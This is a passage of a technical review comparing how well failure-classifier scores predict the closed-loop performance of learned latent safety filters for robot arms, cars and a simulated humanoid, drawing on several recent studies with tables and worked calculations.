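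Conformal calibration of single steps does not solve this problem. Kushwaha and Biron point out that the usual way to extend a guarantee from one step to a whole episode is to divide the tolerated error by the number of steps and by the number of constraints. With one constraint, a limit of 5% over 250 steps allows 0.02% per step, which requires at least 4,999 calibration cases. Those cases must still be exchangeable with the test cases.

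### One latent safety filter in several tests

Nakamura and colleagues tested the latent safety filter in both ways. The car task has only three state variables, so they could compute the exact value function on a grid and check how often the learned function matched its sign. They also tested the fallback policy from 250 starting states in which the exact controller can avoid the obstacle. For comparison, they trained a second system that received the car's true state instead of images.

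| Car task | Learned from images | Learned from the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states judged safe | 75.9% of all states | 77.1% |
| Unsafe states judged safe (misses) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states judged unsafe (false alarms) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe states judged unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| F1 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Starts kept safe by the fallback policy | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The F1 score treats safe states as the positive class. If unsafe states are the positive class instead, the image-based system's F1 is about 0.95. That system missed 1.4% of unsafe states, compared with 5% for the other system, but its fallback policy failed from ten starts, compared with four. The difference of six starts is small, but the system with fewer misses did not have the better fallback policy, so the classification score could not have replaced the test of the fallback policy.

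The fallback policy controlled the car at every step of that second test, so the test was closed-loop for that policy, but it included no nominal policy and no switching between the two. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a similar test for another learned safety function and notes that that test's result does not apply to the deployed filter.

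The researchers also trained a world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape. These are false alarms for a car that can turn right, and they occurred because the recordings contained no right turns.

In the block-lifting task, a simulated arm must pick up a green block standing between two red ones without knocking either over. As described earlier, the value function flagged one recorded failure at step 14 and the classifier flagged it at step 28, and each correctly detected what it was meant to detect. But if failure is already unavoidable at step 14, an override at that step cannot prevent it. The filter must act earlier, and the recording cannot show whether it would have done so or whether the fallback policy would have succeeded.

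To find out, the researchers ran the filter in 50 episodes with different starting positions. The nominal policy came from reinforcement learning, with a reward for lifting the green block and a penalty for toppling a red one. Each episode had one of three outcomes:

- success: the arm lifts the green block and both red blocks stay up;
- violation: at least one red block falls;
- incompletion: both red blocks stay up, but the arm does not lift the green one.

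The study also included a rival filter, SQRL, which estimates the risk of a future failure and overrides the nominal policy when that risk reaches a threshold. SQRL used the same world model and failure classifier as the latent safety filter.

| Controller | Success | Violation | Incompletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
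| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter reduced the number of runs with violations from 18 to 10, and successes rose from 32 to 40. Judged by violations alone, the stricter version of SQRL was almost as good, with one more violation, but it prevented the arm from finishing the task in 35 of the 50 runs. Tightening SQRL's threshold avoided three violations but reduced successes by 30. An open-loop score of the failure classifier could not have shown these differences, because both filters used the same classifier.

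Defining a violation only by whether a block falls also does not measure how bad the failure was. Tabbara and colleagues instead count failure states, so 30 steps of contact with an obstacle weigh 30 times as much as one step.

A stricter threshold does not always make a filter safer. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) trained five filters for a simulated overtaking task, varying only their random initial weights. At one calibrated setting, the filters' violation rates over 50 trials ranged from 2 to 22%, compared with 46% without a filter. The filter with the 22% rate had the largest safety correction. Making the threshold stricter did not steadily reduce violations. The researchers suggest two reasons: the number of trials was small, and the fallback policies had learned mostly from states where the car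 was about to enter the unsafe set, while a strict threshold made them take over much earlier, in states they had rarely seen.

Nakamura and colleagues' replay of a recorded spill shows most clearly why a correct alarm may not be enough to prevent a failure. The filter had learned only from Skittles in a red bag. It prevented the spill when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or put a black cloth on the table, but failed with stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. With the classic bag, it began to override the motion before any sweets fell, but they fell anyway. An open-loop test would have counted this as a failure detected in advance. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had not learned how they move.

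### The same filter with different nominal policies

Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter and threshold to guard two learned policies and a human operator on the real arm. The task was to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained the weak policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. The opening had been sealed from the inside, so nothing fell out and the policy could not learn that this grasp was dangerous. They trained the strong policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person held the bag by the middle.

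| Nominal policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The filter prevented most of the weak policy's spills and made the rest smaller. Without the filter, the weak policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. With it, there were four spills, three of a single sweet and one of 24% of the bag. The strong policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The study needed the weak policy to show a safety benefit and the strong policy to show that the filter leaves good behaviour largely undisturbed.

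The researchers counted only runs in which the arm had grasped the bag. The results omit any runs in which the filter prevented a grasp, so this part of the study measures incompletions less fully than the block-lifting test does.

The human operator controlled the arm through a virtual-reality headset. The filter stopped the operator from pulling the bag up sharply by its closed end, slowed a side-to-side motion, and did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by its open end. The study gives no spill rates for the operator. They would be harder to interpret than the learned policies' rates, because a person may notice an override and try a safer grasp next time, or may come to rely on the filter and move less carefully.

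The violation rate depends on how often the nominal policy proposes dangerous actions and what kinds of danger they create. If a filter prevents 80% of the failures that would otherwise occur, the violation rate is 2% with a policy that would fail in 10% of episodes, and 18% with one that would fail in 90%. The 80% may also change from one policy to another, because different policies create different kinds of danger. Some policies rarely cause violations even without a filter. Kushwaha and Biron trained drone policies with the filter running and a penalty for being corrected. When they switched the filter off, the policies violated the protected limits in at most 2.1% of episodes on average in any task.

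With a perfect filter, the violation rate would not depend on the nominal policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such a filter keeps the robot safe whatever actions the nominal policy proposes, provided the robot starts in a safe state. The proof does not apply to a learned filter that sometimes makes mistakes, so researchers have to report which nominal policy they used.

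Even if a filter prevents every safety violation, whether the robot completes its task still depends on the nominal controller, whose commands the filter corrects. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, analyse controllers that always reach their goal without a filter. Adding a filter based on a control barrier function can create new resting points, where the robot stops short of the goal because the filter's corrections cancel the controller's commands. The number and location of these points depend on the nominal controller, and some are stable, so the robot returns to them after a small push. In simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks, Chen and colleagues removed stable resting points by tuning the controller and the filter together, while keeping the robot in the safe set.

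## Does a better failure classifier make a better safety filter?

In theory, a better failure classifier should make a better safety filter. The safety Bellman equation computes the value function from the margin function, so errors in the margin carry over into the value. If a classifier's output is too high by a constant, V is too high by the same constant everywhere. Suppose the margin for the car described earlier is 0.1 m too high. A filter with a threshold of zero then doesn't intervene until the true value has fallen to −0.1, about 0.89 m from the obstacle's centre. By then the car is 13 cm past the point where it could still avoid the obstacle, so it crashes.

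This error would barely change the usual classifier scores. A constant offset leaves the correlation with the true distance perfect, and it lowers accuracy only on frames in which the car is less than 10 cm inside the obstacle. A dataset may contain few of those. A classifier that is wrong only deep inside the obstacle also loses accuracy, but this does not make the filter worse, because the car cannot get there without first crossing states that the classifier gets right.

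Only experiments can settle whether higher classifier scores go with better filters. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (Yang and Sibai, 2024) compared filters built on four pretrained vision models, but only on recorded videos of simulated accidents. Yang and Sibai also worked on the 2025 study by Tabbara and colleagues, which added closed-loop tests and directly examined whether higher scores went with better filters.

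### Thirteen versions of each component

The study varied the backbone, the image network that does most of the encoder's work. Five of the backbones were pretrained, meaning that they had already learned from large image collections before they saw any data from the robot's task:

- ResNet learned to name the objects in labelled photographs.
- R3M learned from first-person video paired with text.
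- VC1 learned to fill in hidden patches of robot images and ordinary photographs.
- DINO is the DINOv2 network, which learned without labels. Its latent state joins the vectors for all patches of the image, about 75,000 numbers in total.
- DINO-CLS is the same network, but its latent state uses only the one vector that summarises the whole image.

Two more backbones, WM-R and Scratch, started from random weights. WM-R learned to encode images while its world model learned to predict them. Scratch learned only from the training of the classifier or critic.

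The researchers trained a classifier on each of the first six backbones twice, once with the backbone frozen (its weights fixed) and once fine-tuned (its weights adjusted along with the classifier's). With Scratch, that makes 13 classifiers per environment. They then trained 13 safety critics in the same way.

The experiments used four simulated environments. In one, the humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. In another, a car seen from above steers past two obstacles to a goal. In the third, CarGoal, a car with a forward-facing camera drives in an arena with hazards. In the fourth, a car follows another in the driving simulator CARLA. The classifiers and world models learned from recordings of the nominal controllers, with 3,000 episodes for the humanoid and 2,000 for each of the other environments.

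Every filter then ran for 50 episodes from the same 50 random starts. Fine-tuning raised the DINO-CLS classifier's correlation in CARLA from 0.238 to 0.600, but the study has no closed-loop results for CARLA to show whether the filter also improved.

### The humanoid's scores side by side

The table combines the open-loop and closed-loop results for the fine-tuned backbones on the humanoid task, in order of classifier score.

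| Backbone | Classifier's correlation | Failure states per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.620 | 5.30 | 32% |
| DINO | 0.617 | 4.62 | 36% |
| R3M | 0.542 | 0.44 | 50% |
| WM-R | 0.517 | 8.10 | 42% |
| Scratch | 0.494 | 2.82 | 2% |
| VC1 | 0.489 | 1.74 | 0% |
| DINO-CLS | 0.449 | 0.42 | 44% |
| No filter | – | 4.98 | 36% |

ResNet has the best classifier, yet the robot touched the bowl slightly more with the ResNet filter than with no filter. DINO-CLS has the worst classifier, but the robot had the fewest failure states with its filter and finished the task more often than with no filter.

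The fine-tuning results also suggest that a better classifier score doesn't necessarily mean a better filter. Fine-tuning raised ResNet's correlation from 0.451 to 0.620 but barely reduced its failure states, from 5.40 to 5.30. It left DINO-CLS's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.449 compared with 0.451, but cut its failure states from 1.28 to 0.42. Before fine-tuning, the two backbones had the same correlation, yet the ResNet filter let through about four times as many failure states as the DINO-CLS filter.

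A rank correlation sums up the whole table. Leave out Scratch, rank the other six backbones from best to worst classifier and from fewest to most failure states, and let d be the difference between a backbone's two ranks. In the table's order the differences are 4, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 5, ignoring signs. Their squares add up to 54, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 54 / (6 × (6² − 1)) ≈ −0.54

A value of 1 would mean that the better classifier always gave the safer filter, and −1 that it always gave the less safe one. Six points are too few to conclude from −0.54 that better classifiers make worse filters. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 30% of possible orderings would give a value at least this far from zero. Removing a single backbone also changes the value considerably, to −0.9 without WM-R or −0.2 without DINO-CLS. A strong positive relationship would be unlikely to produce this table, but a weak one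 could.

The classifier score is hard to interpret. The simulator does not provide the distance between hand and bowl, so the researchers correlated the classifier's output with the yes-or-no contact labels. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes can score well below 1 this way. For example, if 10% of frames are failures, and the output is spread evenly over a range and falls below zero on exactly those frames, its correlation with the labels is √(3 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.52. DINO-CLS's score of 0.449 therefore does not necessarily mean that it misclassified more frames than ResNet. Accuracy would be a better comparison, but the study shows accuracies only as points on a plot. It describes WM-R as about as accurate as the frozen pretrained backbones and Scratch as noticeably worse.

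The ResNet filter averaged 265 failure states over 50 episodes, against 249 with no filter, but one long contact in one episode could account for the difference. A single episode is much less likely to explain the gap between 265 for ResNet and 21 for DINO-CLS, although the study doesn't report the spread across episodes, which would settle the question. VC1's low count may not mean that it recognises failures well. With that filter the robot never got the apple into the bowl, and it may have avoided touching the bowl only because its hand stayed away from it.

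### The two car tasks

On the simpler car task, four of the fine-tuned backbones followed the same order in classifier quality and filter safety. The classifiers for WM-R, ResNet, VC1 and R3M had correlations of 0.978, 0.966, 0.956 and 0.942 with the true distance, and with their filters the car entered 4.50, 5.50, 7.26 and 7.90 failure states per episode, compared with 8.18 without a filter. DINO-CLS had the worst classifier of the five, with a correlation of 0.908, but by far the safest filter, with 0.60 failure states per episode.

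This task is simple enough for the researchers to draw the true unsafe set next to the sets the critics learned. The set learned with a frozen DINO backbone was less accurate than the one learned with Scratch, and fine-tuning DINO made it much more accurate. The failure states follow the same order, at 9.80 for frozen DINO, 5.96 for Scratch and 2.58 for fine-tuned DINO. Open-loop inspection of the value function therefore agreed with the closed-loop result here, although the comparison covers only three filters and tests the critic rather than the failure classifier.

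On CarGoal, it is not obvious which filter should count as the best.

| Filter on CarGoal | Failure states per episode | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 61.06 | 100% |
| ResNet, frozen, with lookahead | 60.36 | 98% |
| R3M, frozen | 73.42 | 86% |
| DINO-CLS, frozen | 48.62 | 44% |
| DINO-CLS, fine-tuned | 30.68 | 26% |
| VC1, fine-tuned | 19.40 | 24% |
| R3M, frozen, with lookahead | 35.60 | 0% |

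Filters marked "with lookahead" evaluate the predicted next state, and the others use the critic-only rule. The study tested 19 filters on this task, and 15 of them reduced the number of failure states compared with using no filter. Of those 15, 14 reached the goal in at most 44% of episodes. The other, ResNet with lookahead, barely changed the car's results. So no filter made the car appreciably safer while still letting it reach the goal in most episodes.

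Fine-tuning shows the same trade-off. It reduced failure states for all six backbones on CarGoal but lowered task success for five of them. The researchers call the resulting filters overly conservative, which seems fair. VC1 ranks first if only failure states count, even though its car misses the goal three times in four. Any comparison between classifier scores and filter quality on this task depends on how much a missed goal matters relative to a collision, which the study does not specify.

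### One critic, two switching rules

The clearest evidence that a classifier score doesn't fully measure how well a filter works comes from changing only the switching rule. The study ran every frozen filter under both switching rules. The critic-only rule checks Q(z, a), the critic's value for the nominal action a in the current latent state z. The one-step lookahead rule checks V(z′), the critic's highest value for any action in the next latent state z′ that the world model predicts.

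If the critic and the world model were both exact, the two rules would nearly always agree. For a single action, the discounted equation given earlier reads

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), V(z′) }

When γ is close to 1 and the robot has not failed yet, Q(z, a) is negative almost exactly when V(z′) is, though their signs can differ very close to the boundary. For example, if γ = 0.95, the current margin is 0.5 and V(z′) = −0.02, then Q(z, a) is 0.006. At a threshold of zero, the critic-only filter would allow that action and the lookahead filter would override it.

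In practice, both the critic and the world model make errors, and different errors affect each rule. Critic-only requires the critic to be accurate for the nominal policy's action, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned values can be inaccurate for these actions. Lookahead needs the critic only for the best action in the next state, but it also depends on the world model's prediction of that state.

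The table gives failure states per episode for the frozen backbones on the humanoid task, where the figure without a filter was 4.98.

| Frozen backbone | Critic-only | One-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-CLS | 1.28 | 3.64 |
| R3M | 1.88 | 8.14 |
| DINO | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| WM-R | 3.82 | 3.56 |
| VC1 | 4.76 | 4.62 |
| ResNet | 5.40 | 3.74 |

R3M goes from second best to worst, and DINO goes from third to best. The classifier, critic and fallback policy are the same in both columns, so no score for the classifier could have predicted both of R3M's results.

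The researchers attribute the swap to the world models. When they decoded the predicted latent states into images, R3M's predictions looked worse than DINO's. R3M's latent state apparently holds enough information for the critic to evaluate the present situation, but the world model cannot predict well from it. DINO's huge latent state preserves the detail needed for prediction, but the researchers suspect that its size makes a value function hard to learn. DINO-CLS uses the same network with a much smaller latent state and did far better than DINO under critic-only, which supports that suspicion. The researchers did not test it by giving DINO a larger critic or more data.

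The swap occurred on only one task. On CarGoal, lookahead reduced failure states from 73.42 to 35.60 for R3M and from 57.70 to 35.16 for DINO, which left the two backbones almost level. However, R3M's car never reached its goal with lookahead. On the simpler car task, lookahead made little difference to either backbone.

Still, the choice of rule can change the answer to this section's question. For DINO, R3M, DINO-CLS and VC1 on CarGoal, the same rank correlation as before is −0.8 for the fine-tuned versions, 0 for the frozen versions with critic-only, and 0.8 for the frozen versions with lookahead. With only four backbones, chance alone gives a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction a third of the time, so none of these numbers means much. But anyone who had run just one of the three tests could have drawn a confident conclusion that depended on which test they ran.

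In practice, a filter builder must choose between fine-tuning and lookahead, because fine-tuning changes the encoder and the old world model no longer fits it. Retraining the world model takes one to two days per backbone and environment. The researchers recommend fine-tuning with critic-only. They make an exception for the simpler car task, saying lookahead does slightly better there, but their own results contradict this. On that task, all six backbones had fewer failure states with fine-tuning, averaging 4.72 against 7.48 with lookahead.

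### What the filters learned from

The study's design limits what these comparisons can show about classifiers. Where the simulator supplies a true distance to the obstacle, as in both car tasks, the researchers trained the critic on that distance and did not use the learned classifier. The classifier's quality therefore could not have affected those filters. Because the classifier and the critic have the backbone in common, the car results instead bear on whether a backbone that suits failure classification also suits a safety critic.

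Fine-tuning weakens even that link, because the classifier and the critic each adjust the backbone separately and end up with different encoders that share only their starting weights. Scratch is the extreme case, since its classifier and critic started from random weights and share only an architecture. Scratch did worse as a classifier than the frozen pretrained backbones, but under critic-only it gave fewer failure states than their average on all three tasks. Because its classifier and critic share so little, this result is very weak evidence about whether good classifiers make good filters.

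Only the humanoid task is set up to test whether a better classifier makes a better filter, because its simulator gives yes-or-no labels and its critic learned from a classifier's output. The paper does not specify whether each critic used the classifier built on its own backbone, or whether that classifier was the frozen or the fine-tuned version. The humanoid table is a direct test with seven cases if every critic learned from its own backbone's classifier, but it is another comparison of backbones if they all learned from the same one.

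Chance in training may also have affected the ranking. The paper gives one result per filter and mentions no repeats with other random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and other random choices. Mootz and colleagues, by comparison, trained their safety encoder with three seeds. In the overtaking experiment in the previous section, which came from the same research group, five filters that differed only in their initial weights had violation rates between 2 and 22%. Variation on that scale could reorder much of the humanoid table. It might also explain WM-R's odd result, where fine-tuning increased the failure states from 3.82 to 8.10.

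The researchers conclude that a strong failure classifier "does not necessarily translate into an effective safety filter" on the same backbone. They cite DINO, which had one of the highest classifier correlations on three tasks but never the fewest failure states. This example is weaker than it sounds, because fine-tuned DINO was second of six on the simpler car task, and with lookahead it had the fewest failure states of any backbone on both the humanoid task and CarGoal. ResNet on the humanoid task is a better example, subject to the doubts about seeds and about what the correlation measures. The conclusion still holds as stated, and a high classifier score alone is not enough reason to choose a backbone for a filter. But the study never varied the classifier while holding everything else fixed, so it does not show that improving the classifier inside a given filter would fail to help.

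The next study by Tabbara and colleagues, in 2026, did not do so either, but it came close to testing a perfect classifier. They trained filters for a simulated arm that had to avoid objects named in a written instruction. All the filters learned from the exact distance to the forbidden objects, and some received the simulator's full state instead of images. When the arm had to carry a block to a goal, the nominal controller collided in 76% of 50 episodes. With full-state filters, it still collided in 46% of episodes when one filter handled every object and 48% when each object had its own. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 48% with the single filter and 18% with separate filters, but the share of dirt wiped away also fell, from 62% to 9% and 15%, respectively.

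Those filters already learned from a margin at least as accurate as any failure classifier could provide, and camera errors could not have affected them, so the remaining collisions came from another part of the filter.

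## What must a filter get right that a classifier score does not measure?

The simulated arm collided even with exact distances, so a filter needs more than a correct failure set. It also has to compare actions before anything goes wrong, predict failures whose causes the sensors may not detect, and fall back on a policy that gets the robot out of danger. A classifier can label recorded frames almost perfectly without supporting any of these tasks.

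### Margins with a usable shape

A least-restrictive filter only checks whether the value function is above the threshold. A filter built on a control barrier function corrects the robot earlier and by smaller amounts, so it needs accurate differences between values, including at values well above zero.

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues use the safety critic as the barrier function. Their filter runs the action a that is closest to the nominal one and satisfies

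Q(z, a) − ε ≥ κ (V(z) − ε)

V(z) is the critic's value for the fallback policy's action, ε is the usual threshold, and κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that limits how much safety the robot may give up in one step. With κ = 0.9 and ε = 0, an action must preserve at least 90% of the best value available.

Suppose the car from the first section can also turn gently, and is 1.5 m from the obstacle's centre, heading straight for it. The value formula gives V = 0.40. A hard turn keeps V at 0.40, while one step straight ahead lowers it to about 0.356, just below the required 0.36. A slight turn is enough to meet the requirement, so the barrier filter turns the car slightly at 1.5 m. The least-restrictive filter does not intervene until 1.05 m, when it applies the hardest turn available.

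A classifier that outputs +1 everywhere outside the obstacle and −1 inside it makes no mistakes, but using it in place of the distance makes a filter that was meant to act smoothly switch abruptly. V is the lowest margin on the best available path, so apart from discounting it can only be +1 or −1. At 1.5 m every action has the same value, so the value cannot guide the filter toward a turn. The value then drops from +1 to −1 in a single step at the edge of the unsafe set.

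Trained classifiers are less extreme but tend in this direction because the hinge loss is flat beyond its margin. Designers also bound the output so that the safety equation has a unique solution.

Nakamura and colleagues prove a result that relates the two slopes. A function's Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which it changes between any two states. If L_l is this constant for the margin function, L_V for the value function and L_f for one step of the robot's motion, then

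L_V ≤ L_l × max{1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f)}, provided γL_f < 1

The proof compares two states a distance Δ apart. If the current margin determines the value, their values differ by at most L_l Δ. If the next state determines it, they differ by at most (1 − γ)L_l Δ + γL_f L_V Δ. Setting L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_l + γL_f L_V and solving for L_V gives the fraction.

The theorem guarantees that a smooth margin gives a smooth value function. It does not prove that a steep margin always gives a steep value function, although the researchers describe smooth margins as a requirement. With their discount factor of 0.995, the theorem also requires that one step magnify the difference between two states by at most about 0.5%, and contact between a gripper and a bag can easily exceed that. The researchers acknowledge that latent spaces may not meet the assumptions, so the case for smooth margins depends mainly on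 their experiments.

The paper identifies another incompatibility, between how the critic is trained and how the barrier filter uses it. During training in imagination, the fallback policy picks the actions, so the critic learns mostly from cautious behaviour. If that policy never grasps the bag, the critic learns little about lifting it. At run time, the filter uses the critic to rate actions close to those of the nominal policy. Checking the candidates with the world model instead was too slow. The world model took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidate actions and ran out of memory at 50, while the critic alone rated 7,600 in about 10 milliseconds.

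To smooth the margin function, the researchers add a gradient penalty like the one Tabbara and colleagues used. Another term raises the margin for safe states and lowers it for failed ones, and a hinge loss keeps the boundary between them at zero. All three require only "failed" and "safe" labels. To improve the critic, the researchers use the nominal policy to generate about half of the imagined training episodes.

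In simulation, a car's margin function was trained with and without the penalty, and each resulting filter was run 100 times. Without a filter, 41% of runs had no collisions.

| | Without gradient penalty | With gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the classifier | 0.981 | 0.991 |
| Failure frames missed | about 5% | about 7% |
| Largest change in margin in one step | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Average size of an override, least-restrictive filter | 1.5 | 2.0 |
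| Average size of an override, barrier filter | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Runs without a collision, either filter | 97% | 100% |

The two classifiers are almost equally accurate, and the smoother one misses slightly more failures, but its margin changes far more gradually. In the main result, the barrier rule made overrides 45% smaller than the least-restrictive filter did when both used the smooth margin, but only 13% smaller when neither did. That comparison overstates the smooth margin's benefit, because the least-restrictive filter made its largest overrides with that margin. With the barrier rule, override size was 1.1 with the smooth margin and 1.3 without it, and this difference disappeared when the researchers lowered κ from 0.95 to 0.7.

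The hardware results are much clearer. The nominal policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations to pick up an open bag of Skittles. Each filter ran 60 times, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Margin function | Spill | Incompletion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Least-restrictive | smooth | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier | plain classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
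| Barrier | smooth | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so they all had the same violation rate, but they differed in how often the arm finished the task. Success doubled only when the full method combined the smooth margin with the barrier rule. Using the smooth margin with the least-restrictive filter did not help, nor did using the barrier rule with a plain classifier. From the position where the nominal policy always spilled, the full method succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with two for the least-restrictive filter and none for the barrier filter with a plain classifier. From a position where the policy sometimes chose a safe grasp, the full method succeeded in only 40% of trials. It still avoided spills, but it sometimes pushed the arm into situations the nominal policy had not learned to handle.

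Training on the nominal policy's actions also mattered. When the researchers replayed an unsafe diagonal lift ten times, the barrier filter trained without these actions made erratic corrections and failed to prevent the bag from spilling twice.

Bolla measured how well critics compare actions in the same state. At each decision, a vision-language-action model proposed 16 short action sequences, and a simulator labelled each as safe or unsafe. The critics that received the proposed actions had an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.864 when Bolla pooled decisions from many states. Within single states that had both safe and unsafe proposals, it was between 0.551 and 0.560, barely above chance. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both kinds of proposal, so the critics had few examples of the comparison a filter has to make. Nakamura and colleagues describe a similar failure, in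 which the training data also covers too few of the choices the critic must judge.

Designers can sometimes calculate a smooth margin from a formula, but smoothness is not enough. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand not to drop objects, using 0.3 m minus the distance between object and hand as the margin. This margin changes gradually as an object falls, but it does not measure how secure the grip is, because an object held loosely near the palm has a larger margin than one held firmly at the fingertips. The filter has to learn how secure the grip is from what happens next. In tests on the real hand, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%.

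### Failures that are not visible in advance

A smooth value function is no use if the latent state lacks the information that decides whether an action is safe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, studied this problem, and later revised the work under the title *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* They distinguish two kinds of gap:

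- an estimation gap, where the robot's observations do not reveal whether it is failing now;
- a prediction gap, where the observations reveal a failure once it has happened but not whether the next actions will cause one.

Scoring a failure classifier on current observations can reveal an estimation gap, but it can miss a prediction gap entirely because every frame may be easy to label.

The rice-pouring experiment shows why predicting a spill can be harder than detecting one. A robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either filled with rice or empty, and the same motion spills rice only if the bottle is filled. A camera shows a spill clearly but cannot show beforehand what is in the bottle. A touch sensor in the gripper can help, because a full bottle presses on the fingers differently.

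One world model received camera images, and another also received touch. The nominal policy proposed 16 actions at a time, and the filter compared the highest spill probability in the imagined rollout with a threshold. If it was below the threshold, the robot carried out the first eight actions and the policy proposed again. Otherwise the arm stopped. This design, called model-predictive shielding, has no learned value function, so errors in a safety critic cannot explain the results.

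Adding touch raised the F1 score only from 0.988 to 0.991, but the camera-only model rated over half of the action sequences that caused spills as unlikely to cause them.

Even a well-trained classifier can give such ratings. Suppose a full bottle and an empty one look identical, and 40% of such bottles in the training data are full. The best estimate is then that a pouring motion has a 40% chance of causing a spill, whichever bottle the arm is holding. This estimate is correct on average, but a filter that blocks only motions with a spill estimate above 50% would let the arm pour from every full bottle.

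Calibration can prevent most of these misses, but it cannot supply the missing information. Kim and colleagues used held-out recordings to set each filter's threshold, aiming to accept at most 12% of the action sequences that cause spills. The thresholds were 0.24 with touch and 0.02 without it, so the camera-only filter stopped the arm at a predicted spill risk of just 2%.

| After calibration | Camera only | Camera and touch |
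|---|---|---|
| Spill threshold | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Trials with a spill, full bottle | 14% | 14% |
| Pours allowed, empty bottle | 18% | 60% |

The robot spilled equally often with both filters, close to the 12% target, because both were calibrated to it. The filters differed with the empty bottle, where stopping the robot serves no purpose. If a spill in the full-bottle trials roughly means that the filter allowed a pour, the camera-only filter allowed 14% of pours from full bottles and 18% from empty ones, so it barely distinguished them. The filter with touch allowed 14% and 60%, a large improvement, but it still stopped 40% of harmless pours.

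Other studies also find that predicting an action's outcome gives useful information that the current image lacks. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) monitored a real two-armed robot as it grasped cups, boxes, pencils and towels. Shortly before the gripper was due to close, a world model predicted the latent state just after contact, and a simple classifier used that prediction to estimate the chance of a failed grasp. If the estimate was too high, the robot stopped before touching the object. On about 50 live attempts per task, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.90 and 0.97, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for a classifier that used the current latent state. A simpler method that predicted the outcome directly scored less than 0.01 lower than the world model for boxes and towels, so a full world model is not always necessary.

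*ReAP* describes a monitor that predicts the visual effect of a proposed action sequence. When the researchers retrained its predictor with every action set to zero, balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.603. They also measured how early different monitors raised the alarm. An accuracy score for whole episodes counts an early alarm and a late one equally, even if only the early one leaves time to act. On the same test, FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.808, but its first alarm came on average after 81% of a failed episode had passed, counting a missed failure as 100%. The full *ReAP* monitor reached 0.770 and raised its alarm after 33%.

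### A fallback policy that can escape

A filter that recognises danger in time must also act to prevent it. Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hot plate. The nominal policy kept the pan there, and the filter had to lift it before the wax's average temperature passed 77 °C, a limit the researchers checked with a thermal camera. The task has an estimation gap because a colour camera shows some melting but does not measure temperature.

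The experiment compared three filters, each with its own world model, failure classifier, critic and fallback policy. One world model used only a colour camera, and another used colour and thermal cameras. The third received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and thermal images during training, so it needed no thermal camera at run time. Each filter then controlled the arm in 20 trials.

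| | Colour only | Colour, with thermal images in training | Colour and thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | about 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| F1 for the current state | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.999 |
| F1 after 16 imagined steps | 0.899 | 0.943 | 0.986 |
| Trials in which the arm lifted the pan | 15% | 100% | 100% |

The colour-only filter lifted the pan in only three of 20 trials, despite an F1 of 0.899 for predictions 16 steps ahead. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 4 to 39%, but that is still far below the other two filters' results.

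The score looks better than it should because it is calculated with safe states as the positive class, and about 90% of the states were safe. In every 1,000 predictions, the colour-only model identified 83 of about 102 real failures, but it also labelled 148 safe states as failures. With failures as the positive class, the same predictions have an F1 of only 0.50.

The filter's performance also depended on which safe states the model misclassified. When Kim and colleagues used the model to simulate lifting the pan, it predicted the motion correctly but classified the result as a failure. The fallback policy learned from these simulated outcomes, so it learned to avoid lifting, the only action that would have protected the wax.

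In a simulated version of the task, a car starts on a hot plate and must leave before it overheats. The researchers drew the colour images so that burn damage shows only after the car has left the plate. With colour images alone, the fallback policy keeps the car parked on the plate, where no damage is ever visible, but when thermal images are added, it drives off. Staying parked is a good solution to the problem the colour-only policy was given, which was to avoid images that look like failures.

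To detect such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues propose measuring how much an observation reveals about safety. Let X be the observation and Y the label "safe" or "failed". Their mutual information is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

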